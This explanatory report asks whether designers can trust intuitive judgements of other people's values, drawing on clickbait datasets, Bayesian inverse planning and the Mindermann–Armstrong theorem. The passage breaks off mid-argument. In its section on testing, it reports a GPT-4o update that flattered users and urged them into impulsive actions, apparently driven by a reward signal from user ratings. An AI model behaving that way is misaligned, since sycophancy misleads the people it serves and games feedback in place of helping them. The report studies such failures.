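# Can human intuitions about other people's values be relied on in designing AI systems?

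## What is an intuitive judgement about someone's values, and where does AI design use it?

Intuitive judgements about other people's values are quick estimates of what someone else wants, likes or cares about, as when a host sees that a guest would like to go home or a friend knows which joke will fall flat. The person making the estimate (the judge) usually does so without explicit reasoning and often cannot say what it is based on. The person being judged (the target) may never learn that anyone made it. Designers of AI systems make the same kind of judgement about users they will never meet, because a system that serves people needs some account of what they want, and designers have no existing account to consult. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, disagree about how far designers can trust these judgements.

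The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong uses a clickbait detector to illustrate how AI design relies on intuitive judgements about people's values. Clickbait headlines get people to click while telling them little. To build the detector, programmers collect examples, train a neural network on them (a program that picks up patterns from examples), and adjust the settings until the classification looks decent. Deciding what counts as clickbait and what looks decent both take judgement. To label a headline as clickbait, a programmer has to think that people are likely to click on it and that the article is not what they would really want to read. The programmer can check traffic logs for clicks, but has to judge by feel what a stranger would really want. On Armstrong's account, programmers put their own judgements into the system throughout, even when the work may look like ordinary debugging. He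 is relaxed about this as far as it goes, since people's judgements on such matters tend to be similar.

*Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016) describes how a Facebook team reviewed thousands of headlines, checking each other's work. They asked whether a headline withheld information that a reader needs to understand what the article is about, and whether it exaggerated in a way that creates misleading expectations. Software then identified phrases that were common in clickbait headlines and rare in others, much as a spam filter does, and Facebook lowered the ranking of links from pages that kept posting such headlines. One of the team's examples was "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!", the headline of an article about eating too many apples a day. That headline misleads only if readers take it a certain way, so the reviewers had to imagine how a reader would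 interpret it.

In this report, a preference is a person's ranking of one option or outcome above another, such as one headline over another. Values are what the person cares about more generally, including what they would endorse on reflection. Preferences are only partial evidence of values because, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a ranking alone carries no information about the reasons behind it. One reader may prefer a plain headline because she hates being manipulated, another because he is in a hurry. Their rankings match now but may well differ when he has more time.

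### Four points of entry

These judgements enter AI design in at least four places, the earliest of which is writing the objective. In reinforcement learning, where a system tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well, the objective is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action to state how good it is. A system that ranks news stories also needs a score. Nobody knows how to write "what this reader values" as a formula, so designers pick a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. Clicks are the obvious choice, but El-Arini and Tang (2014) report in *News Feed FYI* that clickbait collected many clicks, so Facebook's ranking showed it to more people. The company then also measured whether people who clicked a link stayed away reading or came straight back, and how many of those who clicked went on to like, comment or share. The first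 measure relies on a guess that long reading means the reader found something valuable. The guess is sensible but can fail, since a good article may answer the reader's question in the first line, while a bad one may keep people reading by burying the answer at the bottom.

AI design also uses intuitive judgements in labelling. Companies and researchers pay annotators to rate or compare material, such as headlines or an AI system's outputs, and then train models on the ratings. *The Clickbait Challenge 2017* (Potthast and Hagen, 2018) describes a contest whose organisers had five crowd workers rate each of 38,517 tweets from news publishers on a four-step scale from "not" to "heavily" clickbaiting.

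The same procedure can be used more ambitiously, for value learning, which means having an AI system infer what people value from their behaviour, statements or feedback. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) sets out a general scheme in which researchers ask people many questions about whether one action or outcome is better than another, train a model on the answers, and then optimise an AI system to do well by that model. The paper predicts that direct answers will come mostly from fast, heuristic thinking, so intuition supplies much of the data even when annotators speak only for themselves. Getting people to state or reveal their own preferences is called preference elicitation. It avoids guessing about other people only as long as annotators answer for themselves, and an annotator asked whether a reply would help "the user" is again judging someone else's values.

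Some developers also write a document describing how their system should behave. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses one in training, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which includes estimates of what users want. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay likely doesn't want the content rewritten. A user with one bug to fix probably wants the whole program to work, and probably wants it to stay in the same programming language. The hedges ("may", "likely", "probably") are in the original, and I suspect most people who write essays or code would agree with these estimates. The document doesn't estimate what a user wants when they mention that their boss will fire them if the code stays broken. It says the model might notice the stress and consider whether to address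 it. Askell and colleagues generally favour cultivating judgement over laying down rules, because rules fail to anticipate every situation. One effect is that the system does some of the guessing that its designers would otherwise do.

The last place is testing, where somebody decides that a result looks right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which this went wrong. Before each release, experienced staff talk with a new model at length, a step that the company calls "vibe checks" and admits involves judgement and taste. In April 2025 some of these testers reported that an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, "felt" slightly off. But the formal evaluations looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them into impulsive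 actions, and the company began withdrawing the update within days. One suspected cause was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to its testers. That is decent evidence that a trained hunch can pick up problems the metrics miss, but it is one episode, and it came to light because the release failed. Judging how reliable the testers' hunches are would also require data on launches where someone felt uneasy and nothing went wrong. The hunch was also vague, since the testers worried about tone and style, and nobody in the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy.

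### What would make a judgement correct

Users in the GPT-4o trial seemed to like the model, but the testers had doubts about it. By what standard were the testers right? A judgement about what someone wants could be measured against that person's choices, what they say, how satisfied they are afterwards, or what they would endorse after thinking it over with the relevant facts.

These standards can disagree even over a trivial headline. *Te Ahorré Un Click* (Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto, 2025), a study of clickbait in Spanish-language news, cites a headline that invited readers to find out that day's price of Argentina's unofficial dollar. The article gave the price, 145 pesos. Suppose a reader clicks. By the standard of choice, she wanted the story and the headline served her well. If asked which headlines she likes, she will probably favour one that printed the price, provided she resembles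 the people in Facebook's survey. El-Arini and Tang report that 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read on before clicking. She may still be satisfied afterwards, because the article delivered what it promised. On reflection, she might decide that checking the rate every morning does her no good and that she would rather not see such stories, or that the lost seconds don't matter. Someone who judges that she wants this story is right or wrong depending on which standard counts.

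The word "preference" causes some of the confusion. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, it can mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, a liking for it, or an all-things-considered judgement in its favour. Much of economics and machine learning uses the first sense, called revealed preference, because an observer can record choices.

Considered endorsement is the most attractive of the four standards and the hardest to apply. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* offers a version of it, the answer a person would give after learning about their biases, gaining all the knowledge in the world and thinking for as long as they liked. Philosophers call the end point reflective equilibrium. Nobody has observed a person in that state, and the paper questions whether the concept is well defined for actual people, whose moral judgements come from a messy mix of processes in which reasoning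 plays a limited part. Evidence that ordinary preferences are unstable adds to the doubt. Yet this is roughly the standard Armstrong's programmers have in mind when they ask what the clicker would *really* want. They can log clicks and collect statements in a survey, but their claim is about what the clicker would want on reflection, and they have no direct record of that.

### Agreement, accuracy and confidence

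Faced with this, people who build datasets usually check something else, namely whether the judges agree with one another. Accuracy is the match between a judgement and the target's own values. Agreement is the match between different judges, and all of them can be wrong together. The usual measure for more than two judges is Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

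Here $\bar{P}$ is the share of pairs of annotators who gave an item the same label, averaged over all items, and $\bar{P}_e$ is the share that would match by chance, given how often the annotators use each label. Kappa is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *What Makes You CLIC*, Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues (2025) had five volunteers judge each of some 2,900 Croatian headlines and got a kappa of 0.53. Their final labels split almost evenly between clickbait and the rest. If the individual votes did too, chance agreement was about one half, and two annotators gave the same label about 77% of the time.

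Agreement figures for clickbait vary widely. Potthast and Hagen's crowd workers reached only 0.21 on a four-step scale, and 0.36 after the organisers merged the steps into two. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low figures, because trained experts had reached 0.35 on an earlier collection. The organisers had even tried to make the question easier by asking how heavily a headline used clickbaiting techniques, because they thought that asking whether readers found it deceptive was too subjective. Mordecki and colleagues report 0.825 with three annotators, two of them co-authors of the study. They achieved this by defining clickbait only as omitting information to provoke curiosity, and by dropping the question of whether the article disappoints.

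Kappa measures agreement between annotators, so its rise from 0.36 to 0.825 doesn't show a gain in knowledge of what readers want. The languages and procedures also differ, so the two figures are only loosely comparable. One of the hard cases in the Spanish study was a headline about an NBA game postponed over a positive COVID-19 test, which didn't say which game. Mordecki and colleagues acknowledge that whether this omission matters depends on how much the reader cares about the NBA, but their guidelines label the headline "not clickbait" by convention. The convention is a good way to make the dataset consistent, but annotators who follow it will agree perfectly without learning anything about basketball fans.

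Confidence, the judge's own sense of being right, is a third quantity. *YTClickbait21K* (2026), a dataset of YouTube videos, measures it separately from agreement. Its three raters agreed with a kappa of 0.65, and a further analysis examines how consistent their confidence scores were with one another. Even consistent scores would not show that the raters were right. It is still tempting to rely on confidence in intuitive judgements, because a judge who cannot explain her reasons has little else to show a colleague. OpenAI's testers had only a mild feeling that something was off, and the company gave more weight to numbers that looked firm.

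### Everyday judgement and powerful AI

Armstrong's view is more divided than the clickbait example suggests. He is best known in this area for a formal result that values cannot be deduced from behaviour without added assumptions. He grants that people seem to refute this daily, when they work out what a friend wants by watching them and the friend confirms it. His answer is that people share the needed assumptions without noticing them. He therefore thinks going with the gut is a good policy when humans predict each other, but that they should keep the formal result in mind when programming a powerful AI that could transform the world in strange ways.

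The contrast is plausible, but it combines several differences between judging a friend and designing a machine. Armstrong stresses novelty most. Shared intuitions work in typical situations, and he expects a system built on them to generalise poorly outside those. Scale also differs. A friend judges one person and soon hears about mistakes, whereas a small team that labels headlines or writes a model's guidelines judges for a vast public, many of whom would have judged differently. The stakes also grow with the power of whatever acts on the judgement. A slightly wrong idea of what someone wants does little harm when choosing a birthday present, but it could do great harm in a system that pursues it hard and cannot easily be stopped.

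Any of these can be present without the others. Facebook's reviewers worked at enormous scale, but the headlines were of a familiar kind, and a wrong verdict usually meant only that a publisher lost some traffic. A relative who decides on treatment for an unconscious patient is judging one person's values, with very high stakes. The remedies also differ. A team worried about scale can ask more people, and more varied ones, but that does little about novelty if none of them has met the situation before.

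## How do people work out what someone else wants?

People work out what someone else wants in three main ways. They reason backwards from what the person does, assume that the person resembles them (projection), or rely on beliefs about people of that kind (stereotyping). Most judgements probably mix these. A host who senses that a guest wants to go home may have seen him glance at the clock, be tired herself, and believe that people with small children leave early. Reasoning from actions has the most developed mathematical theory, which also shows where projection and stereotyping fit.

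### Reasoning backwards from an action

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treat the judge as someone who knows roughly how people turn wants into actions and runs that knowledge in reverse. Many different goals could explain the same action, so the judge also needs some idea of which goals are likely. Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{goal}) \times P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal})$$

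Here $P(\text{goal})$ is the prior, the probability that the judge gave the goal before seeing anything. $P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal})$ is the probability that someone with that goal would act this way. To estimate it, the judge needs a planner, meaning a process, rational or not, that turns what a person values into behaviour. The usual assumption is that people mostly choose the better option but sometimes slip:

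$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal}) \propto e^{\beta U(\text{action})}$$

$U$ is the action's utility, meaning its benefits to the person minus its drawbacks. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably they pick the best option. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always pick it.

Suppose Anna walks past a near café to reach a far one. Reaching the near café takes 1 unit of effort and reaching the far one takes 2. The café she prefers is worth 5 to her and the other is worth 2. The judge doesn't know which one she prefers, treats both possibilities as equally likely, and sets $\beta$ to 1. If Anna prefers the far café, her utility is 5 − 2 = 3 for walking on and 2 − 1 = 1 for stopping, so she walks on with probability $e^3/(e^3+e^1)$, about 0.88. If she prefers the near café, the utilities are 0 for walking on and 4 for stopping, so she walks on with probability $e^0/(e^0+e^4)$,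 about 0.018. After seeing her walk on, the judge therefore puts the chance that she prefers the far café at 0.88/(0.88 + 0.018), or about 98%.

That figure depends heavily on what the judge assumes about Anna. In the table she takes the same walk every time.

| What the judge assumes | Chance that Anna prefers the far café |
|---|---|
| Even prior, Anna knows both cafés are open, $\beta$ = 1 | 98% |
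| The same, but Anna chooses erratically ($\beta$ = 0.25) | 70% |
| Anna believes the near café is closed and will have coffee somewhere | 50% |
| Anna believes the near café is closed and could have stayed at home (utility 0) | 66% |
| As in the first row, but the judge began at 10% instead of 50% | 84% |

If Anna is set on coffee and thinks the near café is closed, she will go to the far one whichever she prefers, so the judge learns nothing about her preference from watching her. If she could also have stayed at home, her going out is mild evidence that she likes the far café. The judge has to assume what she believes, how set she is on coffee and what other options she had, because her walk doesn't show any of these.

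### What people infer in experiments

Baker and colleagues tested the theory with animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told 16 people from MIT's subject pool that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals, paused the animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. When an alien went around a wall that had a gap, participants rated one goal nearly twice as likely as another, even though the alien's latest steps fitted both equally well. An alien heading for the less likely goal would have taken the short cut through the gap.

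Across 99 animations, the best version of the model, which allowed for an occasional change of goal, correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97, where 1 is a perfect linear match. A crude rule that used only the alien's last move reached 0.96, because the alien usually walked fairly directly towards something and almost any method would guess what it was. When another 16 people judged what an alien's goal had been earlier on its path, the model's correlation was 0.95 and the rule's was 0.91.

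The last experiment separated the two much better. In it, 23 people judged which of two routes an alien would take from a new starting point, after seeing it make up to four journeys. If the alien kept going out of its way to pass through the same spot, people expected it to do so again. A model that allowed for such intermediate goals correlated with their answers at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for an extended version of the last-move rule. But in the second experiment, the correlation for the model with intermediate goals was only 0.58. The results support inverse planning in general better than they support any one account of what people think goals are like.

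Even young children take into account how much effort a choice requires. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose in *The Naïve Utility Calculus* that people from infancy onwards assume that others maximise reward minus cost. In one of their studies, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally close, but took the cookies when these were closer. Five-year-olds said that the puppet preferred crackers, even though it had chosen each snack once. In another study, children knew that one puppet preferred crackers and that a second liked both snacks equally. Both puppets took cookies from a low box and left the crackers on a high one. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers.

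On this theory, an action that takes little effort is weak evidence of what someone wants. If Anna had stopped at the near café, the judge could have been only 89% sure that she preferred it, because people also stop at places they like less to save themselves a walk. This helps explain why clicks are poor evidence of what readers value. A click takes almost no effort, so a reader may click out of anything from real interest to idle curiosity. Readers also click before they have seen the article. In a study by Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, four-year-olds understood that a puppet could choose a fruit without knowing whether it would like it. When two puppets chose the same exotic fruit and one of them then said "yuck", the children worked out that this puppet had never tried it before. Facebook's engineers used a similar clue when they counted the readers who clicked a link and came straight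 back.

People sometimes choose things they don't value out of ignorance or temptation. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models both. It represents temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ days away counts for only $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. If $k$ = 1, $110 tomorrow counts for only $55, so the person prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts for about $3.44, and $100 in 30 days for about $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when the 30 days are up.

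In one study, researchers showed people maps of someone walking to lunch. In one map, the walker headed for a vegetarian café but went into a donut shop on the way. In another, the walker took a longer route to the café that avoided the donut shop. The researchers asked 120 people, who had already seen evidence that the walker preferred the café, to rate possible explanations. The top-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for the first map and avoiding it for the second. When the researchers left the walker's tastes and knowledge open and let 71 people write their own explanations, false beliefs and plain preferences were more common than temptation. For example, the walker might not have known about a closer donut shop, or might have set out for a noodle shop that was closed.

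Evans and colleagues then showed 50 people someone who chose the donut shop twice and the vegetarian café once, by the long route. Of these people, 54% inferred that the person preferred the café, and the model gave this a probability of 59%. This is weak evidence for the agreement the paper reports. The paper's stated margin of error, 7 points either way, already includes an even split, and a 95% margin for 50 yes-or-no answers would normally be about twice as wide. The result does show that many people don't equate what someone chooses most often with what they value most, and that people who see the same three choices can split almost evenly.

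People can infer a goal even from a plan that fails. If someone keeps pushing a door marked "pull", we can tell that they want to get through it, whereas an observer who assumed near-perfect competence would have to conclude that they wanted to stay outside. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) built a program that makes similar inferences by assuming that people plan imperfectly and replan as they go. It inferred goals from failed and backtracking attempts better than the standard methods they compared it with.

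Newer tests use situations closer to daily life. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) ran six preregistered experiments in which 1,554 people read short stories about pairs of people. In one story, two people at a food truck either bite from the same burrito, fetch a knife to divide it, or walk away. Readers took the shared bites as stronger evidence that the two wanted the burrito when their relationship was formal, since the desire had to outweigh the awkwardness. They took walking away as stronger evidence that the two didn't want it when the pair were close. The researchers built a model of these judgements that added a term for social discomfort to the usual rewards and physical effort, and used a language model to list what else the pair could have done. In the experiments on desire for food, their model's predictions correlated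 with average judgements at 0.99. Without the discomfort term, its predictions barely changed with the relationship.

People also draw on physical knowledge. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, asked 60 people what someone who picked up a block was trying to build, or which first move had led to a finished structure. Their model simulates hands, effort and gravity, so it can predict, for instance, that pulling away one block will drop others into place. Its answers correlated with people's at 0.88, much higher than those of simple rules or a version without gravity. It also predicted response times to some extent, with people answering faster when the model favoured one option more clearly. Shah and colleagues think this suggests that the model captures important aspects of how people reach an answer, as well as the answer itself.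 But they don't claim to have found the exact procedure the mind follows, so people need not be doing Bayesian arithmetic when they make these judgements.

### A good fit is not a correct answer

All these correlations measure how closely people's judgements match a model's predictions, not how closely they match a real person's values. The aliens were dots with no desires, and the pair with the burrito are fictional. Evans and colleagues assumed that people are good at inferring preferences in simple, familiar settings, and judged the algorithm against people's answers. They list finding an alternative to that standard as a priority for future work.

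Suppose Anna walked to the far café because she heard that the near one had closed. It is in fact open, and a hundred onlookers can see this and assume that she knows. Each of them puts the chance that she prefers the far café at about 98%. They agree closely with one another and with the model, but her walk is no evidence of her taste. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say explicitly that their theory describes how people *think* others act, which can differ from how people do act. They also believe that this folk theory gets others right more often than not. That may well be true, but only studies that check observers' judgments against real people's own answers could show it.

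High correlations with average ratings can also hide disagreement among judges. If half the judges say 90% and half say 10%, the average is 50%, and a model that predicts 50% matches that average exactly even though no judge gave an answer close to it.

### Projection

To work out what someone else wants, people need an initial guess, and the easiest place to get one is their own tastes. This makes some sense because tastes overlap a good deal. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that most people enjoy sweets and prefer to save time, and that such shared likes and dislikes help an observer narrow down the explanations for what someone does.

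A simple calculation shows how much weight the judge's own taste deserves. Suppose she has no idea how many people prefer the far café and treats every share from none to all as equally likely. If she knows the preferences of $n$ randomly chosen people and $s$ of them prefer the far café, the chance that the next person does too is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Suppose someone is estimating the chance that another customer prefers the far café. Before she considers anyone's preference, including her own, the chance is 1/2. If she prefers the far café and counts herself as one random person, it rises to 2/3, so projection is reasonable when she knows nothing else. If she then learns that only 5 of 20 other customers prefer the far café, her estimate should fall to 7/23, or about 30%. Without her own preference it would be 6/22, or about 27%. Her preference now changes the estimate by only about three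 percentage points, and if she still puts the chance at 2/3, she is ignoring the other customers.

The calculation also assumes that the judge and the target come from the same population, at least for the question being asked. A programmer judging whether an error message is clear is not representative of the people who will read it, but his own preference that the program not crash may still be a good guide to theirs.

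People can project their knowledge and abilities onto others as well as their tastes. A judge who imagines herself in Anna's place may assume that Anna knows the near café is open and can walk as easily as she can. Suppose walking to the far café would take the judge 2 units of effort, and when Anna stops at the near one, the judge becomes 89% sure that Anna prefers it. If Anna has a bad knee and the longer walk would take her 4 units, the judge should be only about 67% sure. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the same mistake can make people seem unkind. Someone who declines to help may find helping harder than the person asking would, and the refusal looks like indifference.

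Projection is hard to detect among people who are alike because it works so well. Someone who correctly guesses what an old friend wants may have read the friend's behaviour skilfully or simply asked herself what she would want. Armstrong's explanation for such successes, that people share much the same machinery for empathy, would fit either case. The difference shows only when the other person is unlike her. A skilled reader of behaviour can then adjust, whereas someone who has only been projecting will keep guessing what she herself would want, with the same confidence.

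### Stereotypes

Stereotypes also supply a prior, but one based on beliefs about a group. Readers in the burrito experiments relied on such generalisations about couples and coworkers, and the stories they read were set in the United States, where taking a bite of a colleague's lunch is unusual. Designers generalise about users in the same way. When Anthropic estimates that a user with one bug to fix probably wants the whole program to work, it is applying a belief about a kind of person to someone it has never met.

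Stereotypes can be useful if they are true. Suppose that 80% of students prefer the near café. A judge who knows only that Anna is a student will be right four times in five by guessing that she does too. The errors all fall on the fifth of students with unusual tastes, and asking a second judge with the same stereotype won't correct them. Sharing a stereotype also raises annotators' agreement score, whereas annotators who project their own tastes onto others will tend to disagree wherever those tastes differ.

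A judge ought to rely less on a stereotype after seeing what the person does. If the judge starts with a 20% chance that Anna prefers the far café and then watches her walk there, the chance should rise to about 92%. But people can hold stereotypes about competence as well as taste. Suppose the judge also believes that students wander without much of a plan, and so sets $\beta$ to 0.25. The same walk now raises the chance to only 37%, so the judge still thinks Anna probably prefers the near café, even after seeing her pass it.

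## Can a machine learn people's values from behaviour without borrowing human judgement?

A machine cannot learn what people value from their behaviour alone, however much behaviour it observes. When Anna walked to the far café, a judge who thought she planned well drew a different conclusion about her taste from one who thought she wandered. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour is compatible with any values, given a suitable account of how the person turns values into actions. The proof takes one line, but its importance is disputed because people seem to infer values from behaviour alone every day, which the theorem rules out.

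### The theorem and a nightly slice of cake

The paper describes a person by a reward function $R$, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner $p$. The planner's output is a policy, $\pi$, which is a complete description of what the person does in every situation. All the person's good sense, bias and absent-mindedness belongs to the planner. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the person if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

To make the machine's job as easy as possible, Mindermann and Armstrong suppose that it already knows the person's whole policy $\pi$, including what the person would do and say in situations that never come up. The machine can therefore predict everything the person does, and it would learn nothing from further observation. It only has to work backwards from $\pi$ to $p$ and $R$.

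The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. The proof uses a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Because this planner satisfies the equation for any $R$, the policy rules out no reward function.

A machine can reject such a planner for ignoring what the person wants only by relying on a belief about what people are like, and it can't have got that belief from $\pi$. A companion result covers machines that start with a fixed belief about the planner. If that planner can produce the policy at all, some reward function makes it do so. A machine with a mistaken idea of human rationality may therefore find values that fit the behaviour perfectly, with no sign of the mistake.

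Suppose Leo eats cake every evening and then says he wishes he hadn't. Mindermann and Armstrong construct three extreme pairs that fit any policy, and the table applies them to Leo. Not eating the cake and saying nothing each have a reward of 0.

| Reading of Leo | Reward for eating cake | Reward for saying he wishes he hadn't | How he chooses | What would help him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Cake every night and someone to complain to |
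| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 | −1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | No cake and no chance to complain |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed routine whatever the rewards | Nothing makes a difference |

All three readings predict the same behaviour that evening, including the complaint. So does the reading most people would give, that Leo likes cake, cares more about his health, and gives in when cake is in front of him. The anti-rational reading agrees with the ordinary one about the cake, but it assumes that Leo always picks the worst action, so it also implies that he would rather not have paid his rent or phoned his sister.

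Leo's complaint is one more piece of behaviour, so it doesn't settle what he wants. People say such things out of politeness, or to seem more disciplined than they are. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar point about the comparisons used to train language models, where the recorded choice is the same whether someone acted on conviction, on a whim or to steer what the model does later. The paper connects this to David Hume's observation that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be, and Mindermann and Armstrong describe their result in the same terms.

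*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that quantifies the problem. If two worlds produce exactly the same records of a person, but the best action is $a_0$ in one and $a_1$ in the other, a procedure that uses only the records must behave identically in both. Its chances of choosing $a_0$ and of choosing $a_1$ add up to at most 1, so in at least one of the worlds it is wrong at least half the time, and more records of the same kind don't help.

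The paper adds that direct and reliable statements of preference can separate the worlds, as can interventions or justified limits on which worlds are possible. This offers a practical way out, but much depends on whether the statements are reliable. In Mindermann and Armstrong's set-up, the policy already includes everything Leo would say if asked and everything he would do if someone hid the cake, so this evidence only helps after somebody has decided how to interpret it.

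### What a wrong reading could cost

Not knowing $R$ would matter less if a cautious machine could do well under every possible $R$. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove that it can't. They measure failure by regret, which here has nothing to do with how Leo feels after his cake. It is the value lost by following one policy rather than the best available one:

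$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R$$

In this formula $\pi$ is the machine's policy, $V^{\pi}_R$ is the total reward it can expect to collect, and $V^*_R$ is the most that any policy could collect. If every reward function is possible, then for any policy the machine might choose,

$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi',\,R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

In words, the worst case for the machine's policy is at least half as bad as the worst case for any policy whatsoever.

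The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Suppose a machine decides on each of ten evenings whether to serve Leo cake. On one hypothesis, an evening with cake is worth 1 and an evening without it is worth 0. The mirror hypothesis swaps these values. If the machine serves cake on $k$ evenings, it loses $10 - k$ under the original hypothesis and $k$ under the mirror one. The two losses add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, which is half the most any machine could lose. The safest plan is to serve cake on five evenings, which guarantees a loss of 5 under either hypothesis.

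Everitt and colleagues studied systems that receive false reward signals, such as a house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. Mindermann and Armstrong apply the result to people by treating a person's flawed behaviour as a corrupted signal of what the person wants. The bound covers only the worst case. If we thought there was one chance in a million that Leo hates everything he chooses, we wouldn't hedge by serving him cake on exactly half his evenings. But to defend odds like that, we need some reason to think one reading of his behaviour is more probable than another.

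### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't settle it

Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that Occam's razor, the rule scientists usually follow of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, can't rule out the theory that a man hates everything he does. The same rule does overcome similar impossibility results in much of ordinary learning.

They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as Kolmogorov complexity and written $K$. Any pair that fits Leo yields his policy in one short step, by applying $p$ to $R$, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the extreme readings can in turn be built from the policy in a few short steps. For the perfectly rational reading, the program only has to add "give 1 for whatever the policy does, and choose the highest number". For any pair $(p, R)$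 that fits, therefore,

$$K(\text{extreme reading}) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p, R) + c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. The extreme readings are always at or near the minimum.

A related argument applies to sensible readings. If we reverse the sign of both parts of any pair $(p, R)$, the person wants the opposite of everything and the planner treats each reward as its negative. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same. The new program is only slightly longer or shorter than the old one, so the ordinary reading of Leo has a counterpart of almost equal simplicity in which he wants the reverse. Even a small difference in length can matter, because under the usual form of the rule each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. A gap of ten bits would make one reading about a thousand times likelier than the other, but the theorem doesn't show which reading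 has the shorter program.

The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the ordinary reading of Leo is the single symbol "0" and every other reading takes millions of symbols, and the razor would then pick the ordinary reading. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the short steps above add no more than a constant $c$ to a program's length, where $c$ is a number that "we feel is intuitively low enough". Defining a reasonable language is an open problem, so this result about the limits of inference also relies on an intuitive judgement. The judgement seems fairly safe, since reversing a sign is a short instruction in any language that people actually use.

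An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* considers other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem, although for two of the extreme readings the argument works only if planners can take a reward function's code as input. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because in each extreme reading at least one of the two is very simple.

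Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture, and argue informally, that the ordinary reading is considerably more complex than the extreme ones. A full account of someone's biases has to specify how large each bias is in each situation and explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The account also depends on who gives it. They cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a 1974 study in which people disagreed about which choice in a famous gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong later restated the point in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, arguing that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so the extra information must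 come from elsewhere.

One critic objected that the same argument would make Occam's razor useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and that split also has degenerate versions, such as a law that lists everything that will ever happen. The critic also pointed out that an explanation can be very complicated and still be the simplest one available. If Leo's wants and habits produce his behaviour, the shortest program for his behaviour may already contain them, and the extreme readings would then be slightly longer.

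This is a good objection to the conjecture, which remains unproved, but it is weaker against the argument about reversed signs. A physicist who adopted a theory with two cancelling minus signs would lose nothing, because physicists use the theory to make predictions and these would be the same. But a machine that serves Leo would act on the reward function alone, without the planner that cancels the sign.

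### Where people get the missing assumptions

To choose between readings, a machine needs assumptions about which behaviour expresses a person's values and which is a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions, and no observation of the person can establish them. One example is that people who say they regret something usually mean it. This gives the machine a reason to prefer the ordinary reading of Leo to the one in which he is perfectly rational.

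In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong uses anchoring to show how much people assume about each other's values. Anchoring is the tendency to offer less for something after hearing a low but irrelevant number, and nearly everyone regards it as a bias. Armstrong then imagines a seller who compliments some buyers and insults others, and guesses that the insulted buyers would offer less. In another version, the exchange is broadcast to the world. The price may shift by the same amount in each case, but Armstrong calls the response to the number a bias, the response to the public insult perfectly rational, and the response to the private insult something in between. We make these distinctions because we think people care about their pride and reputation but not about matching random numbers. We can't learn this from the prices they offer, because someone who did enjoy matching random numbers might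 make the same offers for the pleasure of it.

But if behaviour leaves everything open, how do people manage to read their friends correctly? Armstrong traces the assumptions they share to roughly the same mental equipment for interpreting one another, because evolution had no reason to build a different kind for each person. If $E_H$ is the equipment of a person H, and $h_K$ is the history of K's behaviour as others see it, then

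$$E_H(h_K) \;\approx\; E_J(h_K) \;\approx\; E_K(\check{h}_K)$$

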